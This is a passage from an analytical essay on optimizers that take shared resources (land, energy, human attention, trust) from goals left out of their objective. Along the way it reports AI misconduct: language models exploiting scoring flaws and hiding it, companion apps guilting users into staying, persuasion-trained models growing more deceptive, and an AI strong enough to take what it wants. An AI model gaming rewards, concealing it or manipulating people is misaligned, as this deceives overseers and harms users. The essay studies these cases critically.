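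Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, try to prevent the fall without predicting it. They take a proxy that tracks the true goal well in a known system's behaviour, and penalize the optimized system for departing too far from that behaviour. This limits optimization strength. Marklund and colleagues prove that such a limit can be valuable in itself, though their model has no shared budget. But a proxy may have tracked the true goal well only because there was slack. For example, happiness tracks total value perfectly between 3 and 3.58, but we can't tell from that range what happens at 3.6.

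Neth discusses a less demanding remedy, which he calls "chill optimization". People let the system run and stop it when things get worse overall. They don't have to measure every attribute, but they must notice the decline in time, attribute it to the right cause and still be able to switch the system off.

Delay alone can defeat this plan. Suppose people notice a fall in total value two months after it begins. If the optimizer raises happiness by 0.2 units a month, they stop it when happiness is about 3.98 and total value is 6.04, with nearly all the gain gone. If it raises happiness by a third of a unit a month, beauty is already at zero when they act. A faster optimizer therefore needs faster oversight, even if it would eventually reach the same point as a slower one. Neth cites 2025 research in which language models exploited flaws in the scoring of coding and problem-solving tasks and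 hid that they were doing so. Such concealment would lengthen the delay.

Watching resources may give an earlier warning than watching results. When a limit starts to bind, its shadow price rises above zero, so sudden bids for previously unused land, water or electricity are a sign that the slack is nearly gone. Resources without an owner don't provide this warning, because an optimizer can take them without bidding.

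## Whether growth can outrun an optimizer's demands

Slack need not run out if people keep making more of it. Better seeds, cheaper solar panels and new mines all add to the supply of useful things, and the added supply could sustain an omitted good. But a strong optimizer's demands can grow too, so whether growth protects the omitted good depends on whether supply grows faster than those demands.

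### The arithmetic of the race

An omitted good's supply is the total multiplied by its share of the total. If the total grows by a fraction *g* each year and the share shrinks by a fraction *d*, the supply holds steady or rises only when

(1 + *g*)(1 − *d*) ≥ 1

Take an economy with 100 units of resources, half of which go to omitted goods. The total grows by 3% a year, so after a century it is about 1,922 units. The outcome depends on how fast the omitted share shrinks:

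| Yearly fall in the omitted share | Share after a century | Units for omitted goods | Units for the stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.6% | 127 | 1,795 |
| 4% | 0.8% | 16 | 1,906 |

In the first case, the omitted goods have more than twice the resources they started with, even though their share has fallen sharply. In the second, they have lost two-thirds of their original resources, even though the economy is 19 times its original size. A maximizer would still prefer the second case, although the stated goal gets only 6% more than in the first.

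The early years of such a race can be misleading, as they were on the island where some of the rats made art. Say an optimizer starts with 10 of the 100 units and its use grows by 5% a year, while the total grows by 3%. The amount left for everything else rises from 90 units to about 630 over 94 years, then falls to zero over the next 26.

In all these examples, something slows the optimizer down. A strict maximizer, like the landlord who cared only about grain, would take each new unit as it appeared. Growth can help only if a law, an owner or some practical difficulty is already protecting the share of resources left for omitted values.

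### How long the total can grow

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky calculates what would happen if the world economy kept growing by 2% a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, which is less time than people have been farming, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Nobody could get beyond our galaxy in that time, so each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies as large as today's.

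Karnofsky therefore expects growth to fade, end in a catastrophe, or speed up until it reaches its limits. Faster growth would reach those limits much sooner, within about 250 years if the economy doubled every year and in about 20 years if it doubled every month.

Energy runs short sooner than atoms do. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy uses a growth rate of 2.3% a year, which is close to the historical rate for world energy use and amounts to a tenfold increase every century. Starting from today's 18 trillion watts, demand would exceed all the sunlight that reaches Earth after just over 400 years, and the Sun's whole output after about 1,300.

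Switching to another source, such as nuclear fusion, would not remove Earth's limit on energy use, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it must get hotter to radiate more. By Murphy's formula, waste heat from steady 2.3% annual growth in energy use would warm the surface by less than 1°C after two centuries, so people would have little early warning. The warming would reach 6°C or 7°C after three centuries and roughly 50°C after four. By then people would be producing about as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, and within a few more decades the surface would be hot enough to boil water.

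Murphy expects energy growth, which has already slowed over the past 50 years, to end long before anything boils. He also thinks total energy use could shrink. His article marks 50 years since *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report that modelled population, food, industry, pollution and nonrenewable resources. In most of the model's runs, the world economy grew past what it could sustain and then collapsed before 2100, because the damage took decades to slow growth. Economists heavily criticized the report. Murphy replies that it explored tendencies and made no explicit predictions, and that it is too early to call the model wrong.

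Omitted goods can run out of room well before the economy does. In a 2011 version of the calculation on the blog Do the Math, Murphy found that at 2.3% growth, solar panels of 20% efficiency would have to cover all the land on Earth in 275 years. He then asked where people would grow food, and one could ask the same about forests.

These dates also assume growth at a human pace. Waste heat becomes comparable to absorbed sunlight once energy use has risen about 10,000-fold, which would take 13 years instead of 400 if AI systems doubled energy use every year. Moving industry into space would avoid the heat, but the nearest resources would probably still be used first.

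### Value without more matter

Output can grow without using more materials. A counsellor can earn more without using more steel, and a better motor does the same work with less power. Economists call this *decoupling*. According to Murphy, the energy the world uses per dollar of output has been falling by about 1% a year, so output has grown by roughly 3% a year while energy use has grown by roughly 2%.

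Murphy expects the gains from efficiency to run out. Electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Once those gains end, growth would have to come from activities that use hardly any resources. If the supply of physical resources stopped growing when half the economy depended on them, and total output still rose tenfold a century, the physical share of the economy would fall to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200.

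Food and energy would then be almost free. Murphy finds this absurd, because one person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. He concludes that essential goods in limited supply will keep some minimum price, and that this eventually stops growth in everything else too.

The economist Noah Smith disagrees on his blog, Noahpinion. He accepts the physical limits but points out that air is finite and essential, yet costs almost nothing.

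I think Smith's reply works for an economy of people but not for one with an insatiable optimizer. Air has a shadow price of zero because plenty is left after everyone has breathed as much as they like. Food could become nearly free if the population stopped growing, since a person can eat only so much. But an AI system that always had a use for more energy would leave none over, so energy would have a price however rich everyone was.

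In a follow-up essay, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky grants that value could in theory grow without more matter. Someone might discover an experience so good that people valued it at 10⁷¹ times today's world output. To show how good it would have to be, he imagines that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. Even if every atom in the galaxy became a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds, an economy growing by 2% a year would have to be worth more than that after about 9,000 years.

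Moving life into virtual worlds wouldn't avoid the problem either, because people would still need physical resources to build and run the computers, as Murphy argues in UC San Diego Today.

The outcome for omitted values also depends on whether the optimizer can keep advancing its own goal without using more physical resources. A system that maximizes revenue might do this by selling better songs, but one that maximizes steel will need iron however ingenious it becomes.

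### Bidding for things that cannot multiply

In a 2026 interview with two economists, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said, "What is scarce tells you where the value will accrue." Economists apply this idea to wages by asking what happens to them when AI systems can do every job. Much of the answer depends on whether production needs something, such as land or energy, whose supply stays fixed while AI workers multiply.

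Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula for output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

*L* is the combined labour of people and AI systems, *K* is buildings and machines, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. In a competitive market, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which here is *aY*/*L*.

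Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, and AI multiplies labour and machines by 1,000 while land stays fixed. Output rises about 500-fold, but there is 1,000 times as much labour, so the wage falls by half. Technology would have to become twice as productive to restore the original wage.

The same formula has a less obvious consequence. The rent on a hectare is *cY*/*W*, so the amount of land that a day's wage can rent is the wage divided by the rent:

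(*a*/*c*) × (*W*/*L*)

The level of technology, *A*, has dropped out, so in the example a day's wage rents a thousandth as much land as before, no matter how fast technology improves. This matters a great deal to someone who wants a garden, or to hikers who want to pay a landowner to keep a forest, but less to someone who wants grain, because better technology gets more grain from each hectare. Growth can therefore outrun an optimizer's demands for goods that people make from land without outrunning its demands for land itself.

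Barnett expects technology to keep wages up at first, perhaps for many years after AI can do every job. But technology has physical limits, and he expects wages to fall as progress slows and AI workers keep multiplying. When people did all the work, wages could not stay below the cost of survival, because workers would starve and the shortage of labor would push wages back up. AI workers would remove that floor if they needed much less energy than people do. Barnett guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100, though he says the argument is not airtight.

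Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gets a more optimistic result by assuming that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In his model, computers can do any job with enough computing power, and its supply grows without limit. Wages end up no higher than the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker, because employers will not pay more than that.

Suppose it would take 100 units of computing power to replace everyone's work, and each unit produces $1. If the economy also has 100 units of actual computing power, output is $200 and workers earn half of it. Once the economy has 9,900 units, output is $10,000 and workers earn 1% of it. They earn $100 in both cases, so labour's share of income can collapse without pay falling.

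Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone needs land or energy, because it would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He thinks the harm would be limited even then, because AI could help expand the supply of land and energy, and wages plus the income from such scarce resources would still rise. "We own these other factors just as we own labor", he writes.

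That "we" groups together people who gain and people who lose. Imagine a tenant who grows 3 tonnes of grain on a hectare and pays 1 tonne in rent. An AI-run company then offers the owner 5 tonnes for the same hectare. If the owner accepts, people as a group receive 5 tonnes instead of 3, but all of it goes to the owner. The tenant and any skylarks nesting in the field have to leave.

The models disagree mainly because they assume different limits on production:

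| What limits production | Human wages as AI workers multiply |
|---|---|
| Buildings and machines, which take longer to build than AI workers take to copy | Fall until construction catches up |
| Nothing fixed, since all inputs except human labour can grow | Hold steady or rise, while labour's share of income approaches zero |
| Land or energy, while technology improves quickly | Can rise |
| Land or energy, once technology has nearly stopped improving | Fall, possibly below subsistence |

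Low wages would not have to make people poor, because people could live on investments, government payments or charity, as Barnett notes. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, predict that living standards will rise sharply even as wages collapse. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, which gives them an interest in this conclusion. Their prediction also depends on people keeping their property and their votes. A government could tax the rising rents on land and share out the money, and the tax would not reduce the amount of land. But the government would still have to decide to spend some of that money on forests, which would cost more than before.

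### The build-out so far

The rush to build data centres for AI is a small test of how quickly supply catches up with growing demand. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and in 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that their use would more than double by 2030. Nobody building them wants households to pay more for power, but data centres and households draw on the same grids.

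American households paid about 13 cents for a kilowatt-hour in 2020 and about 17 cents in 2025, a rise of roughly 30%. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over those years, so most of the increase was ordinary inflation. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimate that data centres have raised average wholesale prices by 2% to 6%, according to KTRH's *Households Nationwide Can Expect Rising Electric Bills as Ai Surges On* (2026). If wholesale power makes up half of a household's bill, that adds only 1% to 3% to the bill. Fuel prices, storm damage and the replacement of old power lines also raise bills, and Consumer Reports' *Inside the Energy Affordability Crisis* points to utilities' large profits.

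Public concern has risen much faster than that. USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026) found that Google searches for electricity prices reached a record in March 2026, more than three times their peak before the AI boom. More than one in ten of these searches also mentioned AI.

A new data centre can even make power cheaper for its neighbours. If a grid costs $1,000 a year to maintain and sells 100 units of electricity, each unit has to cover $10 of that cost. If a data centre buys another 25 units, each has to cover only $8. As long as generating the extra power raises the price of a unit by less than $2, households save money. This works while the lines and power plants have spare capacity. When they are full, more have to be built to supply the data centre, and everyone may have to pay for them.

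Parts of the United States seem to have reached that point. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states, pays power plants to promise to be available in a future year. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent monitor attributed well over half the cost of the 2025–26 auction to data centres, including some not yet built. Plant closures and stricter rules for counting capacity also contributed. The next two auctions both hit a price cap, and in December 2025, about a year and a half after the ninefold price rise, PJM still couldn't buy as much capacity as it wanted for 2027–28.

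Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) lists what is holding construction back: grid connections, gas turbines, transformers, water, and the metal gallium, about 99% of which China refines. Spending more cannot quickly increase their supply. The article adds that much of the profit goes to the owners of the scarce inputs, as the models with fixed land would predict.

Memory chips are a more direct example of the competition. AI processors need a fast kind of memory that is made in the same factories as the memory in laptops and phones, but uses about three times as much silicon per gigabyte. Samsung's price for a common 32-gigabyte module rose from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November. AI demand contributed to the increase, as did production cuts that memory makers had made after a glut in 2023. In December 2025, the chipmaker Micron announced that it would stop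 selling memory under its consumer brand to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. A new memory factory takes two years or more to build, so higher prices first moved existing chips from one group of buyers to another.

By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, labour's share of income from American nonfarm business fell from more than 60% in 2000 to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Most of that decline came in the 2000s, long before today's AI systems. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, the growing power of large companies and older forms of automation. AI may now be adding to the decline, partly by raising the profits of chipmakers and cloud companies, but we can't tell how much from the share alone.

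It also can't show whether workers are losing anything, since in Restrepo's model the share falls towards zero while pay stays the same. Tracking how much land, housing and electricity an hour's pay can buy would be more informative. If that amount kept falling in the places where AI companies were bidding for the same things, rising output would not be protecting workers from the competition.

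## Human attention and time as budgets that do not grow

Time is the clearest case of a shared budget, because neither invention nor wealth makes the day longer. An hour's pay may buy more electricity next year, but someone who is awake for 16 hours and spends two of them on a phone will still have 14 left for everything else.

People can still get more time for a particular purpose. A washing machine frees hours they once spent on laundry, and a longer life gives them more days. But the freed hours come from another part of the same day, and each extra day still has only 24 hours. Spare time is also hard to find, because time that looks wasted is often rest.

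Attention is even scarcer than time. A cook can listen to the radio while stirring soup, since stirring takes little thought, but few people can follow a film and comfort a friend at the same time. A parent who spends the evening at home reading messages gives the children time but not much attention.

### What information uses up

The economist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay, quoted at length by the blog Conversable Economist (2015), that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared this to the way a place with many rabbits is short of lettuce because the rabbits eat it.

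Simon added that information mostly uses up the time of the people who receive it. If someone spends a minute writing a message to 1,000 colleagues and each spends a minute reading it, the colleagues together spend nearly 17 hours on it. Simon suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it, and the answer usually alarmed them but didn't make them cancel their subscriptions.

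Speeding up the supply of information can therefore make the shortage of attention worse. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, retells Simon's story of a foreign office whose teleprinters fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with much faster printers, apparently without asking whether the foreign minister and staff could read the extra messages.

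Simon argued that a new machine or department saves attention only if it takes in more of the information that people used to receive than it gives out, or in his words, if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the same panel, pointed out that paying attention includes interpreting what you see, deciding what to do about it, acting, and learning from the result. A summary that halves someone's reading may still leave them most of that work.

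### More hours or better hours

Suppose a company optimizes a video app for the minutes people spend on it. Minutes are the stated goal, and sleep, friendship and exercise are omitted attributes. Every extra minute on the app has to come from something else the user would have done. Users' finite attention similarly limited the recommender in the formal model.

People lose little by watching a video while they wait for a bus, so an app that takes 20 minutes a day may do no harm. An app that takes six hours a day uses more than their idle time, so it also takes time from other things they would have done.

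The value of an hour can rise, though, even if the number of hours cannot. A good tutor might teach in one hour what used to take two. This is how growth can help with a fixed budget, but the gain depends on what happens to the rest of the evening. Say someone has four free hours, and an hour with friends is worth 5 to them. An hour on the app is worth 3 at first and 4 after an improvement:

| | Hours on the app | Hours with friends | Value of the evening |
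|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| After, with the same hours | 1 | 3 | 19 |
| After, with one hour moved | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| After, with two hours moved | 3 | 1 | 17 |

The app is better in every row after the first, but the person is better off only if they don't spend much more time on it. A system rewarded for minutes would score highest in the last row. So would one rewarded for the value it delivers, because three hours worth 4 each add up to more than one hour does. The second row would score highest only if the system's goal included the hours with friends.

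If an hour on the app became worth 6, moving all four hours there would raise the value of the evening to 24. The person would be better off by this measure, but their friendships would get no time.

### What an engagement ranking selects

Social media companies have run something like this experiment for years. Many rank posts by *engagement*, meaning how likely a user is to reply, share or linger. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted.

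In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each person questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones, and they rated the political tweets the ranking selected 0.18 lower. The selected tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24.

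Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. But the ranking raised users' ratings of what they saw only slightly overall, and they rated the political tweets it chose as worse. Because overall ratings still rose, this conflict is much milder than the one in the formal model.

Milli and colleagues then ranked the same 20 or so tweets by what each user said they wanted. The top ten were less angry and less partisan, and they made readers happier. But the new ranking cut partisanship mostly by removing tweets from the other side, and it reduced hostility towards the reader's own side but not towards the other. Asking people what they want brings some omitted values into the goal but may leave out others, such as understanding one's opponents. The pool was also small, and half of it came from the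 engagement ranking. A platform with millions of posts might find polite ones from the other side that readers would welcome.

The audit covered only a couple of weeks. If writers learn over the years to produce whatever the ranking favours, the chronological feed will come to resemble the ranked one, and comparing the two will understate the ranking's effect.

### Paying people to leave

Experiments that remove an app show what people had been giving up to spend time on it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,743 American Facebook users in 2018 and asked how much money each would need to stay off the site for four weeks. About three-fifths named less than $102, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen subset of that group $102 to stay off.

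Leaving freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People also reported spending less time on other social media and more time offline, including time with friends and family and time watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, about 25 to 40 percent of the effect of a typical psychological intervention such as therapy or group training.

People who left Facebook spent 15% less time on news and did worse on questions about recent events, although their views on policy became less polarized. So the hour on Facebook seems to have competed with time for friends while helping people stay informed.

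A much larger experiment two years later measured time use more accurately. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They offered about a quarter of participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and paid the rest $25 to do so for one week. Some participants let the researchers track which apps they used on their phones.

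People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it that way. An index of emotional state rose by 0.060 standard deviations in the Facebook group and by 0.041 in the Instagram group, though the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

The two experiments had different results about where the hours go. The second has the advantage of using phone records, which are more reliable than memory. But it took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people had fewer chances to meet friends, and phone records don't cover time on televisions or laptops.

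If the Instagram result is real, it also suggests that the same hours on a phone can be better spent. People felt a little better without spending more time offline, probably because the other apps they used were slightly better for them than Instagram.

### Time with chatbots

Chatbots also take up time that people could spend with each other. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked almost 1,000 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The people who spent the most time using it were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot. Time with the chatbot may have replaced time with people, but participants chose how long to talk, and those who were already withdrawing from their friends may have chosen to talk more.

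In randomized trials with about 3,500 people, Kirk and colleagues (2025) adjusted how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Over four weeks, people enjoyed the more relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek out AI companionship. A month of heavy use brought no detectable improvement in their psychological or social health.

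Users increasingly wanted to return even as they enjoyed each visit less. Such users are ideal for a system rewarded for the time people spend on it, and a company that tracked only return visits would think the product was improving.

Some companion apps also try to keep users talking after they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that several popular apps often answered a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or by hinting at something they would miss. In the paper's experiments, these replies kept people talking longer, mostly out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the extra time.

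None of these studies followed people for years, and a lonely person with nobody to call may lose nothing by talking to a chatbot. The studies are better evidence of what holds people's attention than of how much friendship people lose.

### When writing is cheaper than reading

AI systems can also use up attention even when they aren't designed to hold it, by making text so easy to produce that nobody has time to read it. Volunteer moderators check submissions to arXiv, a preprint server where researchers post papers before formal peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

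Before AI, the time it took to write a paper limited how many papers moderators had to check. Suppose a paper takes 200 hours to write and ten minutes to check. A thousand authors working 40 hours a week then produce 200 papers a week, which need 33 hours of checking, or about one full-time moderator. If AI cuts the writing time to 20 hours, the same authors produce enough papers to occupy about ten moderators, and the goal of publishing more papers doesn't account for the moderators' time.

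Poor submissions often hurt other authors. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were sending many poor papers and taking a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. He warned that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result (Gault, 2026).

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. It called the cap a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out what to expect from authors who use AI. Over the previous year, it had already stopped taking most review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to find an established author to endorse them, and announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop.

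Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports. That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to judge the policy. The cap is also easy to get around because it applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting.

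Avasthi (2026) objects that, under the cap, moderators' time determines how much science enters the record each month, however much science people are doing. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. A researcher whose AI tools produce three good results a month has to hold one back or find a co-author to submit it.

SocArXiv, a smaller server for the social sciences, limited submissions by subject. In November 2025 it stopped taking most papers about AI for around three months, partly to ease the pressure on its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). A blanket pause is quick to apply because nobody has to read the papers, so this one presumably turned away some good work.

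Volunteers who maintain open-source software have the same problem. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data. In July 2025 he wrote that about a fifth of that year's security reports were AI slop and that only about one in 20 reports overall identified a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour or more. At that rate, the team spent at least 30 person-hours for every real vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026.

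Stenberg's time remained short even as AI improved. By the spring, he was receiving far less slop and many more good reports, which took hours of his day to handle. This was a better use of his time, since it fixed real flaws, but it still left him less time for other work.

### Machines that read

The best evidence that AI can free attention comes from breast cancer screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and most of the tissue they see is healthy. A Swedish trial randomly assigned half of its 105,934 women to screening in which an AI system examined the images first. The system sent low-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

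*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a negative result. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers between screenings, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. In the interim results, based on the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the other, a 44% reduction. AI therefore helped with the stated goal of finding cancers while also saving radiologists' time, which the goal omitted.

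This system passes Simon's test because it takes in every image and returns a risk score and a few marks. A program that writes papers fails the test, since it turns a short request into 20 pages for a stranger to check.

The 44% refers to the number of readings, and Springer Medicine quotes the researchers as saying that they did not measure the time saved. They estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 readings an hour. The true figure would be lower if radiologists took longer over images that the AI had marked. Some of the saved time may also go to further tests, since clinics recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group for these, compared with 2.0% in the other group.

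The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were fairly experienced. But Denmark's national programme has had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI cut reading work there by 33.5%, while radiologists found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

### Who gets the freed hour

Gommers hopes that radiologists will use the time saved for other clinical tasks, which might shorten patients' waits. A hospital could instead employ fewer radiologists, or screen more women with the same number. The trial cannot show which of these will happen, because people still have to decide how to use the time.

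What happens to a freed hour depends a lot on whether someone else is rewarded for claiming it. A hospital assigns a radiologist's morning work and has patients waiting, and no outside company earns money by occupying that time. But many companies earn more when they fill a phone user's evening. That may be why the hours people saved by leaving Instagram went to other apps, even though nobody had planned this.

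Open inboxes use up saved time in a similar way. Suppose a new tool halved the time arXiv's moderators need for each paper. If submissions kept doubling every two years, the moderators would be as busy as before within two years. People might even submit more if they knew that moderators had become faster. A cap can preserve the saving because, like a fishing quota, it limits how much each sender may take.

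Ownership protects people less here than it protected forests and farm animals. People own their attention, and nobody can sell it without their cooperation, but they can give it away a minute at a time without ever deciding to. In the 2018 experiment, about 80% of those who left Facebook agreed that leaving had been good for them, but many still wanted a substantial payment to stay away for another four weeks. They may have valued Facebook for things the well-being questions didn't measure, or their habits may have been stronger than their judgment.

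Two findings support the second explanation, at least in part. Several weeks after the 2018 experiment, those who had left were using Facebook's app 22% less than the others, although the payments had ended. In a later experiment with about 2,000 Android users, Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song offered people a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Those who received it cut their use of social media and similar apps by about a sixth without being paid to. They apparently wanted to spend less time on these apps than they had been.

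Such limits protect people's time by letting them decide how to spend it before the app has their attention. The AI systems that compete for that time could help them keep to the decision. But a system rewarded for minutes of use has an incentive to make the limits hard to find, and the more persuasive it is, the more easily it can get people to switch them off.

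## Trust as a resource that can be spent or built

An app that talks people out of their own time limits uses up their trust as well as their time. Unlike time, which is fixed, trust can grow as well as shrink. A mechanic who does an honest repair gets paid, and the customer becomes more willing to come back. One who bills for a part the car didn't need gets paid more, but loses the customer if the customer finds out.

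Pursuing the same stated goal, profit, can therefore build trust or use it up. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model reputation as capital that attracts future business. They separate the quality of a seller's ratings from the length of its record, since a perfect score from three customers brings in less work than the same score from three thousand. A strong reputation gives the seller more to lose by cheating, but also more to gain, because customers hand over larger jobs.

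### When honesty pays

Suppose a seller earns 10 in each period by dealing honestly and 12 by deceiving customers. Once anyone detects the deception, the seller earns nothing from then on. The seller discounts future earnings by a factor of 0.9 per period.

Honesty is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which adds up to 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100.

Let *p* be the chance of detection in each period, and *V* the value of deceiving for as long as possible. The seller gets 12 now and has a chance of 1 − *p* of being able to continue, so:

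*V* = 12 + 0.9(1 − *p*)*V*

*V* = 12 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9*p*)

A seller does better to be honest when *V* is below 100. This requires 0.1 + 0.9*p* to be more than 0.12, so *p* must be more than about 2.2%. Even a seller who could expect to deceive people for 40 periods before anyone noticed would do better to be honest.

Small changes to the example can reverse this:

| Situation | Chance of detection above which honesty pays |
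|---|---|
| The original example | 2.2% |
| Deception earns 20 instead of 12 | 11% |
| The next period counts for half as much as this one | 20% |
| The next period counts for a tenth as much | No chance is high enough |
| A detected seller can start again under a new name, at a cost of 22 | 10% |
| A new name costs nothing | No chance is high enough |

A seller who is about to leave town is in much the same position as one who barely values the next period. So is an AI system that will soon be strong enough to take what it wants without anyone's consent. Anonymity matters because someone can escape punishment by taking a new name. Poor detection can be enough by itself to make deception worth more than honesty. At a 1% chance of detection, deception is worth about 110 and honesty 100.

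More capable AI could move these numbers in either direction. A better liar gains more from each lie and is harder to catch. But a patient system that valued each period at 0.99 times the one before would find honesty worthwhile at any detection rate above 0.2%.

### Training models to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models compete for approval. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between two versions of each message. They trained the models on the winning versions and, in the variant below, also on the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the models' messages about new products, candidates and stories for misrepresentation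 or disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

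Deception increased in five of the six cases, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The best-known figure from the experiment, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Most messages were honest both before and after training. The increases in sales misrepresentation are also small compared with the noise, since three checks of the untrained Llama model gave rates between 1.8% and 2.5%. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography, sales misrepresentation still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average.

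The gains in popularity seem to carry over to real people, at least for sales. Human judges preferred the trained Llama model's product description in 56% of 925 comparisons.

Nobody in the experiment bought a product, discovered that the pitch was false and went elsewhere next time. The chance of detection was effectively zero, so the results show what competition does when competitors face no consequences for losing trust. El and Zou note that real users could use outside knowledge and penalize made-up claims.

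### Scarce or merely unrewarded

Accuracy might have suffered because lies persuade people better than the truth does, in which case the two goals compete. Or it might have suffered because training didn't reward it. A much larger set of experiments with real people helps distinguish between these explanations.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited nearly 77,000 British adults and had 19 language models try to change their minds on political issues. A model with web search checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

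The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. But with that instruction, only 62% of claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conversations the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

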